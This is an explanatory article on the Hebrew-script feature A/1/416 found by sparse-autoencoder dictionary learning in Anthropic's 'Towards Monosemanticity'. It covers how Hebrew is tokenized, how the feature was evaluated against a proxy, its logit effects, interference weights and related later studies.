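# The Hebrew-script feature in Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity"

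## What is the Hebrew feature, and how was it found?

A/1/416 is a feature inside a small language model, a pattern of internal activity that, at its strongest, appears when the model is reading text in Hebrew script. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted it along with 4,095 other features and examined it closely as one of four. Anthropic's short announcement of the same title (2023) lists Hebrew text, along with DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements, as an example of what the features represent. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand neural networks by breaking them into parts that people can understand.

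A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes long lists of numbers to predict the next token. In the part of the model relevant here, each number is the output of one neuron, a simple unit that combines its inputs into a single value. The values of all the neurons on one token form an activation vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a direction in that space. It has a strength on every token, which is zero on most of them, and the feature is active, or "fires", when its strength is above zero.

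### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron would be the natural place to look for a Hebrew detector, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so someone who sees it fire learns very little about what the model is reading.

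A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Packing features this way causes some interference, which is tolerable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few tokens, because two overlapping features then seldom fire together. Features for different languages are well suited to this, since a passage in one language is rarely also in another. Bricken and colleagues make this point about their Arabic feature, and it also applies to Hebrew.

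They had also tried to avoid the problem by training models in which very few neurons fire at once. The neurons stayed polysemantic, and a toy case shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, so training favors it.

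Later work complicates both parts of this account. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, obtained highly interpretable neurons from a sparse design, though in a five-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories much narrower than general text. When they trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, the compression produced superposition, which supports the superposition hypothesis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can be as sparse a set of units as learned features when researchers trace how a model reaches an output. This weakens the general case against neurons but leaves open whether any one neuron has a single meaning, because a handful of neurons could account for an output while each also fires in unrelated contexts.

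### The model and the autoencoder

The model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with only one layer. Its attention block lets each position draw on earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block that follows has 512 neurons, whose activations the researchers decomposed. Each neuron applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The residual stream, the vector that carries information between the blocks, has 128 dimensions.

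Bricken and colleagues trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection they chose over Anthropic's internal data so that others could reproduce the work. They used that much text for such a small network because they suspected that heavy training would make its internal representations cleaner, and having only one layer made this practical. A one-layer model also probably has fewer features to find, and its MLP neurons affect its predictions almost linearly. However, the model is very weak, and findings about it may not hold for deeper models.

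To find features, the team used dictionary learning, which looks for a large set of directions (the dictionary) such that a few of them at a time add up to any given activation vector:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector for one token, a list of 512 numbers. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of that feature on this token. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. For the Hebrew feature, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed pattern across the 512 neurons, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is a number that rises when the text is in Hebrew.

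The tool that learns the directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that takes in an activation vector and tries to rebuild it from a few active features. Its first half, the encoder, computes the strengths:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

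In the run that produced A/1/416, $\mathbf{f}$ holds 4,096 strengths, one for each feature. The encoder matrix $W_e$ has 4,096 rows and 512 columns, and each row measures the evidence for one feature. The decoder matrix $W_d$ has 512 rows and 4,096 columns, and its columns are the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$. The vector $\mathbf{b}_e$ sets a threshold for each feature. The vector $\mathbf{b}_d$ is the offset $\mathbf{b}$ from the first formula, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

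Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

$X$ is the set of activation vectors and $|X|$ is their number. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, which in practice the researchers averaged over the 512 entries of the vector. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Every active feature adds to the penalty, so minimizing the loss favors using few features per token. The length of each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is fixed at one because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

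The researchers ran the transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile and kept the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each, 10 billion vectors in all. They trained the autoencoder on just over 8 billion of these, using none twice. At four points in training, they looked for features that had stopped firing and restarted them using inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

The autoencoder received only activation vectors, without text, labels or information about the model's predictions, so nothing in its training specified Hebrew. It learned a Hebrew feature because Hebrew text produces a distinctive enough pattern of neuron activations, often enough, that a dedicated feature reduces reconstruction error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. After training, the researchers chose contexts that interested them and concentrated on the feature most active in each,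 although other features usually respond to parts of the same context.

The dictionary is imperfect. Of its 4,096 features, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the MLP block's predictive benefit, though they think this figure is probably too generous. They had no single measure of success and relied partly on whether the features looked interpretable. In *Update on how we train SAEs* (sparse autoencoders), Conerly, Templeton and colleagues describe a later training setup that they call a significant improvement on the one used for this dictionary.

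In the label A/1/416, "A" is the transformer, "1" is the dictionary learning run on that transformer, and "416" is the feature's arbitrary number within that run. The team also trained a second transformer, B, which differs only in its random starting point, to check whether the same features appear in both. Other runs on transformer A have dictionaries of different sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features. Neurons are labeled similarly, as in A/neurons/32.

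### How Hebrew text reaches the model

The model never sees a Hebrew letter as a shape or a sound. It sees tokens, and two conventions determine what they look like.

Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, gives each character a number and groups the numbers into blocks, mostly by script. In Unicode's code chart *Hebrew* (2025), the block runs from U+0590 to U+05FF (the numbers are in base 16). The letters run from U+05D0, alef, to U+05EA, tav, and take up 27 places because five letters have a separate form for the end of a word. The block covers a script and includes a few characters for Yiddish, so "Hebrew" in the feature's name is best read as "Hebrew script". "Towards Monosemanticity" does not report how A/1/416 behaves on Yiddish.

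UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, then turns each number into one to four bytes. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, sets out the rule. Characters from U+0080 to U+07FF, which include all of the Hebrew block, take two bytes with the bit patterns 110xxxxx and 10xxxxxx, and the bits of the character's number fill the places marked x. The letter shin, ש, works out as follows:

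1. Its number is U+05E9, which in binary is 10111101001.
2. The first five bits, 10111, go into the first byte and give 11010111, or D7 in hexadecimal.
3. The last six bits, 101001, go into the second byte and give 10101001, or A9.

So ש becomes the bytes \xd7 \xa9, where \x marks a hexadecimal byte. UnicodePlus' *Unicode Character "ש" (U+05E9)* lists the same pair. Every other Hebrew letter also begins with \xd7, because their numbers share those first five bits. Vowel points and the accents used for chanting scripture mostly begin with \xd6. Bricken and colleagues describe \xd7 as the first token of "most characters in the basic Hebrew Unicode block", but only 41 of the block's 88 characters start that way. The description does fit Hebrew as people normally write it, without vowel points.

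The last step is the tokenizer, which cuts the stream of bytes into tokens. The model's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), and tokens such as \xd7 imply that it works on bytes. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) explains that BPE starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. A Hebrew letter stays split into two tokens unless its two bytes occur together often enough in the text used to build the tokenizer. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) adds that tokenizers built only on English leave text in other languages closer to raw bytes.

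Bricken and colleagues give an example of a split letter in Arabic script, ث, which reaches the model as \xd8 followed by \xab. They give no such example for Hebrew, but they mention both Hebrew characters and incomplete ones among the tokens that A/1/416 makes more likely, so the vocabulary evidently has single tokens for some Hebrew letters and splits others. They don't report whether ש has its own token.

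Because of this split, a feature for Hebrew script has to respond to context as well as to individual tokens. In valid UTF-8, \xd7 as a first byte can only begin a character from the Hebrew block, so that token alone identifies the script. The second byte can also occur in other scripts, since \xa9 completes ש after \xd7, the Arabic letter ة after \xd8, and é after \xc3. To register \xa9 as Hebrew, the model has to use the token before it, which the attention block makes possible. This follows from the encoding, not from an experiment in the paper.

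### Why Hebrew, and what the researchers set out to show

The other three features in the close study respond to Arabic script, to DNA sequences written as long strings of A, C, G and T, and to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and two symbols. All four contexts have a well-defined set of characters, which for Hebrew and Arabic comes from the Unicode blocks. A program can therefore score how likely a token is to belong to the context, and the researchers can compare the feature with this score, which the paper calls a proxy, over millions of tokens. This would be hard for most features. The paper's example is text about fantasy games, which no list of characters can pick out.

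"Towards Monosemanticity" acknowledges that the four features were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". The Hebrew feature is therefore evidence that dictionary learning can produce a clean, checkable feature, but poor evidence of how often it does. To address that question, one of the researchers separately scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons.

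For each of the four features, Bricken and colleagues try to establish five claims:

1. **Specificity.** When the feature is active, the context is usually present. For A/1/416, this means that the text is usually in Hebrew script.
2. **Sensitivity.** When the context is present, the feature is usually active.
3. **Downstream effect.** The feature changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the context, so a Hebrew feature should make Hebrew characters more likely to come next.
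4. **Not a neuron.** The feature does not correspond to any single neuron. If it did, dictionary learning would have added nothing. The worry is a real one: *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes learned features that closely track one neuron each, in transcoders, a related kind of network that imitates what an MLP layer does.
5. **Universality.** Dictionary learning on a different model finds a similar feature.

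"Towards Monosemanticity" puts the most effort into specificity, because a polysemantic unit fires on clearly unrelated things. It treats gaps in sensitivity as less of a concern, since another feature often covers the missing tokens. The paper discusses all five claims most fully for the Arabic-script feature. The Hebrew passage is only a few short paragraphs and relies in places on the Arabic discussion.

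## Does the feature fire only on Hebrew, and on all of it?

Bricken and colleagues answer this question using the proxy, a score they compute for Hebrew script. Some of the feature's apparent mistakes are actually mistakes in that score.

### How the proxy scores a token

For a string of text $s$, the proxy is a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{score}(s)=\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Hebrew})}{P(s)}$$

$P(s)$ is the probability of the string in the full training data, and $P(s\mid\text{Hebrew})$ is its probability in Hebrew-script text. A positive score means the string is more common in Hebrew-script text than in the full training data. Features add to the model's next-token scores, which are on a logarithmic scale, so the researchers expected features to track log-likelihoods and chose a logarithm for this score.

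Estimating $P(s\mid\text{Hebrew})$ directly would take a statistical model of Hebrew. Bayes' rule avoids this:

$$P(s\mid\text{Hebrew})=\frac{P(\text{Hebrew}\mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{Hebrew})}$$

Dividing both sides by $P(s)$ and taking logarithms leaves

$$\text{score}(s)=\log P(\text{Hebrew}\mid s)-\log P(\text{Hebrew})$$

The score therefore depends only on how likely the string is to be Hebrew and on how common Hebrew is overall. The paper's appendix works through the Arabic case and applies the same recipe to other scripts. For Hebrew, it sets $P(\text{Hebrew}\mid s)$ as follows:

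- If every character in $s$ belongs to the script's Unicode blocks, the value is 1.
- If any character falls outside them, the value is $10^{-10}$.
- If $s$ is a single token that holds only part of a character, the researchers sample random occurrences of that token and use the fraction that belong to Hebrew.

They estimate $P(\text{Hebrew})$ by running the same test on a random sample of the data.

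How strongly a feature fires on a token can depend on the tokens before it, so the researchers score several strings that end at the current token and keep the highest score. For Hebrew, this matters mainly when the tokenizer splits a letter across tokens. The byte \xa9 is ambiguous alone, but \xd7 \xa9 together make ש, which gets the value 1.

The table gives example scores in natural logarithms. Hebrew's 0.1 percent share of the text is an assumption, since Bricken and colleagues give no figure for Hebrew (Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent). The 2 percent in the last row is also an assumption.

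| Current token | Best string ending there | Probability of Hebrew | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole Hebrew letter | The letter | 1 | +6.9 |
| \xa9 after \xd7 | Both bytes, ש | 1 | +6.9 |
| A space or full stop between Hebrew words | Any | $10^{-10}$ | −16.1 |
| \xa9 after \xd8, the Arabic letter ة | \xa9 alone | 0.02 | +3.0 |

Hebrew and English share the same Unicode characters for the ordinary space and the full stop, and both lie outside the Hebrew block. Every string that ends at a space contains that space, so taking the highest score among those strings cannot help. In a normal Hebrew sentence, the proxy therefore switches to "not Hebrew" at each word boundary and back at the next letter.

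The last row shows a possible error in the other direction. A token only has to be Hebrew more often than the average token to score above zero, and a stray byte in the middle of an Arabic letter could do so. How often this happens depends on the sampled fractions, which the researchers do not list.

### What the feature fires on

To measure specificity, the researchers plot a histogram of the feature's strength over the tokens where it is active, and color it by proxy score. They report that Arabic script accounts for 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, fires, about 620 times the script's share of the training data. The proportion rises from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where its strength is above 5.

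"Towards Monosemanticity" describes the histogram for A/1/416 but gives no percentages. Strong activations are highly specific to Hebrew script. Some get non-Hebrew scores, but a significant share of these appear to be on whitespace and punctuation. Weak activations include other material, especially "other languages with Unicode scripts", which presumably means scripts other than the Latin alphabet.

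The punctuation cases are hardly errors. In a Hebrew sentence, a Hebrew letter usually follows a space, so a feature that helps predict the next token should stay on there. For the DNA feature, the researchers looked at random examples where the feature and proxy disagreed. In all but two, the feature had correctly fired on a DNA sequence that the proxy missed, for instance because of a space between groups of three letters. They report no such check for Hebrew, so some of the strong activations may be real errors.

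### Are the weak activations noise?

Weak activations on other languages are harder to dismiss, because a passage of Russian, for example, is clearly not Hebrew. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the Arabic feature's weak activations on the wrong text could come from an imperfect proxy, uncertainty in the model or an imperfect autoencoder.

An imperfect proxy can explain activations on spaces and punctuation, but not on whole words in another script. The model's uncertainty is a better candidate explanation for those. Uncertainty is to be expected because the model has only one layer and receives letters as separate bytes. If the feature's strength reflects the model's confidence that the text is Hebrew, weak activations would be reasonable guesses, and some of them should be wrong.

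The autoencoder would cause a different kind of error. If the dictionary has no feature for a pattern the model uses, the autoencoder can only approximate that pattern with small amounts of other features. A Hebrew feature could then fire weakly on another language that lacks a good feature. A feature direction slightly off from the ideal one would have a similar effect. Both are mild forms of polysemanticity, and the researchers accept that their features probably have some: "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

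The researchers also warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when you view only the examples that activate them most strongly. For this reason, when they blindly scored features and neurons, they divided each one's range of activation strengths into 11 equal bands. Some features fit their interpretation in every band, while others fit it over the top 60 percent of the range and quickly became less clear below that. The researchers do not say which pattern A/1/416 follows.

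The weak activations of A/1/416 fall mostly on text that resembles Hebrew in being non-English and often split into bytes, unlike the activations of the neuron that responds to citations, HTTP requests and Korean. Even if they are numerous, these weak activations barely change the model's predictions, because a feature's effect on the next-token scores in a one-layer model is roughly proportional to its strength. When the researchers weighted the Arabic histogram by strength, most of the total came from Arabic text. They give no weighted version for Hebrew, but the description of its strong activations suggests a similar result. A strong activation of A/1/416 is therefore a good sign of Hebrew script, but one barely above zero is less reliable.

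### How much Hebrew does it miss?

Bricken and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.55 between the strength of A/1/416 and the proxy, but not the share of Hebrew tokens on which the feature fires. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 for no linear relation and 1 for a perfect one. The correlation falls if the feature fires outside Hebrew or fails to fire on Hebrew, so it combines specificity and sensitivity. The researchers think a companion feature, A/1/1016, may account for some of the Hebrew tokens that A/1/416 misses.

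The same statistic for the other three features runs from 0.38 to 0.8:

| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Influences on the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DNA, A/1/2937 | 0.8 | No other feature specializes in DNA, but the proxy misses sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases |
| Arabic script, A/1/3450 | 0.74 | Other features cover the prefix "al-" and the first byte of split letters |
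| Hebrew script, A/1/416 | 0.55 | Another feature may cover some tokens, and shared punctuation gets non-Hebrew scores |
| Base64, A/1/2357 | 0.38 | The proxy also responds to hexadecimal strings, which have a feature of their own |

Each correlation depends on the proxy as much as on the feature, so these numbers do not rank the features by quality. The base64 feature has the lowest correlation, but the researchers find it quite specific to base64 and attribute the low number mostly to an overly broad proxy. Unlike the other proxies, the DNA proxy gives a yes-or-no answer and always considers at least two tokens together, since a token such as CAT also occurs in ordinary English. Hebrew and Arabic make the fairest comparison because their proxies use the same method. The gap between 0.55 and 0.74 probably means that A/1/416 matches its script less closely, token for token, than the Arabic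 feature matches its own, but it does not show whether the cause is firing on other text or missing Hebrew tokens.

A simplified calculation shows how much the figure leaves open. Suppose that the feature is either on or off and that each token is either Hebrew or not. Let $h$ be the share of tokens that are Hebrew, $f$ the share on which the feature fires, and $b$ the share for which both are true. The correlation is then

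$$r=\frac{b-fh}{\sqrt{f(1-f)\,h(1-h)}}$$

If Hebrew and the feature are both rare but often coincide, $fh$ is tiny compared with $b$, and $1-f$ and $1-h$ are both close to 1. This gives

$$r\approx\frac{b}{\sqrt{fh}}=\sqrt{\frac{b}{f}\times\frac{b}{h}}$$

The ratio $b/f$ is what Bricken and colleagues call specificity and statisticians usually call precision. The ratio $b/h$ is sensitivity. The correlation is about the square root of the product of these two ratios.

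The square of the 0.55 correlation is about 0.30. If we assume, for illustration, a specificity of 0.8, close to the Arabic feature's 0.81, sensitivity would be 0.30 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. Out of a million tokens with 1,000 in Hebrew, the feature would then fire on about 380 of the Hebrew tokens and 95 others. At a specificity of 0.95, sensitivity would be about 0.32. A correlation of 0.55 would also fit a feature that fired on every Hebrew token but had only 30 percent of its firings on Hebrew, although the histogram is evidence against that.

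Real activations vary in strength, which can shift the estimate either way. If a feature fired on every Hebrew token and nothing else, but the standard deviation of its activations on those tokens equaled their mean, its correlation with a yes-or-no proxy would be only about 0.71. On the other hand, weak false alarms lower the correlation by less than the simplified formula assumes, so the feature could be missing more Hebrew than the formula implies.

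Split letters could also explain much of the shortfall. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic letter, the Arabic feature typically fires only on the last token. If A/1/416 does the same and every Hebrew letter is split in two, the feature could detect every letter and still miss half the tokens. In the simplified case, its correlation could then be no higher than the square root of 0.5, again about 0.71. This is an extreme case, since the tokenizer evidently keeps some Hebrew letters whole, but it shows that low sensitivity to tokens doesn't necessarily mean the model fails to detect Hebrew.

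### Does a single neuron already do this?

Bricken and colleagues look for the neuron whose activations correlate most strongly with the feature's. In earlier experiments, they also tried picking the neuron that contributes most to the feature's direction, but this occasionally missed a similar neuron that correlation found, perhaps because neurons operate on different scales.

The neuron that best matches A/1/416 is A/neurons/489, with a correlation of 0.1. A straight-line prediction from the neuron would therefore account for about 1 percent (0.1 squared) of the variation in the feature's strength. The same neuron is the closest match to the Arabic feature, where the researchers describe it in more detail. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the tokens it makes more likely appear to include Russian and Korean ones. Someone who saw it fire could guess that the text was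 not English, but not that it was Hebrew.

As a cross-check, the researchers searched every neuron's top 20 examples for characters from the main Hebrew block and found none. A similar search for Arabic found one neuron with a single Arabic example. Searching top examples gives weaker evidence than the correlation, which covers a neuron's whole range of activations, because a neuron could respond moderately to Hebrew while more common languages filled its top 20.

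These results rule out a single Hebrew neuron, but a small group of neurons could still track Hebrew together. The Arabic feature has coefficients with a magnitude of 0.1 or more on at least 27 neurons. The three largest are negative, so those neurons are less active when the feature is present. The paper gives no such count for Hebrew. Even if the group were small, someone would still have to find the right neurons and weights, which dictionary learning does.

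### Does it track a script or a language?

The evidence so far is about Hebrew script rather than the Hebrew language. The proxy is computed only from characters, so it scores Yiddish in Hebrew letters the same way as Hebrew and treats Hebrew in Latin letters, such as "shalom", as non-Hebrew. Bricken and colleagues did not test romanized Hebrew. If A/1/416 fired on it, their method would count that as a false positive.

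The Arabic feature responds to Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which are different languages in one script, so the Hebrew feature, A/1/416, more likely represents a script than a language too. Its effect on predictions also supports this reading. It makes Hebrew characters more likely to come next, which would help in a Yiddish passage but hurt in the middle of "shalom", where the next letter is Latin. This suggests, but does not show, that training would tend to discourage the model from using this direction for romanized Hebrew.

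Two studies of larger models compare scripts directly, though neither includes Hebrew, and their results seem to conflict. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) took matching sentences in 11 languages and used a program to convert those in non-Latin scripts to Latin letters. In Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, they selected the features that fire mainly on one language or a few, first for the original text and then for the romanized text. They then computed the Jaccard overlap of the two sets, which is the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one.

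The overlap between native and romanized text was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanized text and English was near zero. Shuffling the words of each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap often stayed above 0.7. The larger models could translate romanized text well, so a failure to understand it does not explain the low overlap.

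Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found far more overlap using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Sentences can be converted exactly, letter by letter, so the script changes and everything else stays the same. Across 300 sentences in Gemma-3-27B, the features active on the two versions overlapped by 0.73 on average. Serbian and Russian versions of the same sentences, both in Cyrillic, overlapped by only 0.50, so changing the language reduced overlap more than changing the script did. Cyrillic text takes more tokens, but the difference in token count explained only about 3 percent of the variation in overlap.

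Karne points out that romanized text of the kind Verma and colleagues used is largely synthetic and rare in models' training data, so romanization changes both the script and how natural the text is. By contrast, people do write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two results.

The studies also count different features, which may matter as much. Verma and colleagues keep only features that are selective for language, whereas Karne counts every feature active on the last token of a sentence. Many of those presumably concern topic or grammar and should not change with the alphabet. At one middle layer, Karne found about 22 active features per text. If two texts with 22 each share 18 or 19, their overlap is about 0.73, and the other three or four in each could be specific to a script. The last token is also probably a punctuation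 mark, which is the same in both scripts, so features for particular letters may not be active there.

Karne's results show that script still affects individual features. Among features whose labels describe a topic, 34.6 percent failed to fire on the Cyrillic version of a relevant sentence at layer 53 of 62, compared with 25.6 percent for the Latin version. At layer 16 the two rates were almost equal.

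Verma and colleagues' study is a closer guide to A/1/416 than Karne's. It examines features that are selective for one kind of text and takes them from MLP activations, as Bricken and colleagues did, while Karne uses the residual stream. Its models are much larger and have many layers in which to connect two spellings of a word, yet their language features still mostly separate by script. A one-layer model has less opportunity to make that connection. Karne's high overlap is compatible with this, because a Hebrew-script feature could be one of the few that change when the script does.

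## What does the feature do to the model's predictions?

A feature could track Hebrew script closely without affecting the model's predictions, because text in a distinctive script leaves a distinctive pattern in the activations whether or not the rest of the model uses that pattern. The autoencoder was trained without information about the model's predictions, so if A/1/416 fires on Hebrew and also makes Hebrew predictions more likely, the training objective did not build in that match. Bricken and colleagues therefore treat a feature's effect on the output as separate evidence from when it fires.

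### From activation to next-token scores

A language model finishes its computation by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A feature's logit weight for a token is the amount that one unit of the feature's activation adds to that token's logit. Computing it means following the feature's direction through the rest of the model:

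1. Write the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ as a row of 512 numbers, one per neuron.
2. Multiply it by the MLP block's output weights, $W_{down}$, which have 512 rows and 128 columns. This gives what one unit of the feature adds to the residual stream.
3. Apply an approximation of layer normalization, a step that subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The matrix $\pi$ removes the mean, and the diagonal matrix $L$ stands in for the scaling.
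4. Multiply by the unembedding matrix, $W_{unembed}$, which has one column per token and converts the residual stream into logits.

In one line:

$$\mathbf{v}_i=\mathbf{d}_i\,W_{down}\,\pi\,L\,W_{unembed}$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ holds one logit weight per token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. "Towards Monosemanticity" shifts each feature's weights so that their median is zero.

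When the feature has strength $f_i$, it adds about $f_i v_{i,t}$ to the logit of token $t$. This is nearly exact in a one-layer model because only layer normalization and the unembedding come after the MLP block. The only nonlinear step is the division by the standard deviation, which varies by position. This division scales all the logits at a position by the same factor, so approximating it poorly would distort the estimated size of a feature's effect much more than the estimate of which tokens it affects.

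In a deeper model, later layers can also read and transform a feature, so the direct path may reveal little. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed similar weights for features throughout Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Almost no features in the first layers had weights concentrated on a coherent set of tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. When they switched off features with coherent weights in Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the logit of each feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for matched features without coherent weights. A/1/416 comes from its model's only MLP block, right before the output, where logit weights should be most informative.

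### What A/1/416 makes more likely

"Towards Monosemanticity" reports that the feature makes the model more likely to predict Hebrew characters and partial characters, including the lead byte \xd7. These tokens form a small, separate peak in the feature's logit weights, while most other tokens have weights near zero. Raising \xd7 makes sense in Hebrew text because, when a letter is split across tokens, the model has to produce that byte before the rest of the letter.

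The companion feature A/1/1016 fires on \xd7 and makes the bytes that can complete a Hebrew letter more likely. The two features could therefore alternate as the model writes: A/1/416 makes \xd7 more likely, \xd7 activates A/1/1016, A/1/1016 makes a second byte such as \xa9 more likely, and the finished letter activates A/1/416 again. Bricken and colleagues describe a similar cycle for Tamil and call it common in scripts whose characters are split into multiple tokens. The Hebrew cycle is an inference from what they report about each feature.

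An example with invented numbers shows how logit weights affect probabilities. Suppose A/1/416 has an activation of 5, and its logit weight is 0.5 for every Hebrew token and 0 for every other token. It then adds 2.5 to the logit of each Hebrew token, which multiplies that token's odds against any non-Hebrew token by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. If Hebrew tokens would otherwise have a combined probability of 20 percent, their odds rise from 1 to 4 to about 12 to 4, a probability of 75 percent. The odds of one Hebrew letter against another stay the same, so in this example the feature makes Hebrew more likely without favoring any particular letter. At an activation of 0.2, the same weights would multiply the odds by only about 1.1 and raise the probability to less than 22 percent.

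### Interference weights

The main peak has some width because the feature slightly raises or lowers the logits of many tokens unrelated to Hebrew. Researchers call these small effects interference weights and attribute them to superposition. Every feature acts through the 128 dimensions of the residual stream, and the vocabulary has far more tokens than that, so the tokens' directions overlap. Raising the logits of Hebrew characters therefore also changes the logits of tokens whose directions overlap with theirs. Training puts little pressure on the model to remove a small boost to an English word in a Hebrew passage if other parts of the model already make that word very unlikely.

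A Hebrew feature in a much larger model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, seems to behave the same way. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the tokens this feature raises most are Hebrew letters and short strings such as של ("of"). The tokens it lowers most include "completely", "blazing" and "nymph", which have no evident connection to Hebrew or to one another.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, tested the explanation where they knew the right answer, by training a tiny network to copy 100 features through a 20-dimensional bottleneck. Ideally, each feature would affect only its own copy, so any other connection is interference. They measured how much removing each weight changed the network's error. The histogram of weights had a large mass near zero and a smaller group of useful weights, and they showed that it resembles the plot for A/1/416.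 They call the work preliminary, and the two histograms match only in overall shape, since the toy one pools all features and the Hebrew one shows a single feature. Hebrew is also an easy case, because for the base64 feature, useful weights and interference overlap, so size alone cannot separate them.

Even a large weight can be interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured how individual weights affect the loss of a trained one-layer transformer. In that model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only do harm. One feature responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its largest logit weights are on Arabic-script tokens, where they are useless or harmful.

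A Chinese feature in the same model is a closer parallel to A/1/416. Its largest weights are on the East Asian full stop and the leading bytes of Chinese characters, and Turner and colleagues found that these weights reduce the loss. The tokens that A/1/416 makes more likely also fit its context, so interference is unlikely to explain why it raises them. Measuring how much this helps the model's predictions would still require an intervention.

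### Switching the feature off and forcing it on

Bricken and colleagues list three ways in which logit weights could make a feature look more important than it is. The weights could be too small to matter even when multiplied by the activation. The feature could fire only where other features make the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely, and multiplying odds of one in a million by 12 changes almost nothing. Or the approximation of layer normalization could be poor. They conclude from interventions on the model that none of these is a problem in practice.

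The researchers first ablate the feature. They run a passage through the model up to the MLP block and use the autoencoder to compute the feature's strength, $f_i$, on each token. They then subtract the feature's contribution, replacing the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x}-f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, run the rest of the model, and record how the probability of each actual next token changes. The rest of the vector stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the autoencoder's other errors don't affect the comparison.

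In the Arabic example in "Towards Monosemanticity", ablating the feature A/1/3450 made every Arabic-script token in a short passage less likely and the full stop more likely. Across two ranges of activation, the feature helped the model predict Arabic script, and its effects were larger where it was more active. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

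For Hebrew, the paper discusses only logit weights and refers readers to its online feature browser, which displays ablations for every feature. The Arabic figures can't be used in their place, because A/1/416 matches its proxy less closely than the Arabic feature does and may divide its role with A/1/1016 differently. If the logit weights are a good guide, ablating A/1/416 should make Hebrew letters and \xd7 less likely in Hebrew passages and affect second bytes less, though the paper does not report this result.

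An ablation result would also be specific to this dictionary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines six language models and covers features tied to one token, a narrower kind than A/1/416. Removing such a feature lowered its token's logit, but how much the model depended on the feature varied with the autoencoder, and the feature for the same token could be largely redundant under one family of autoencoders but not another.

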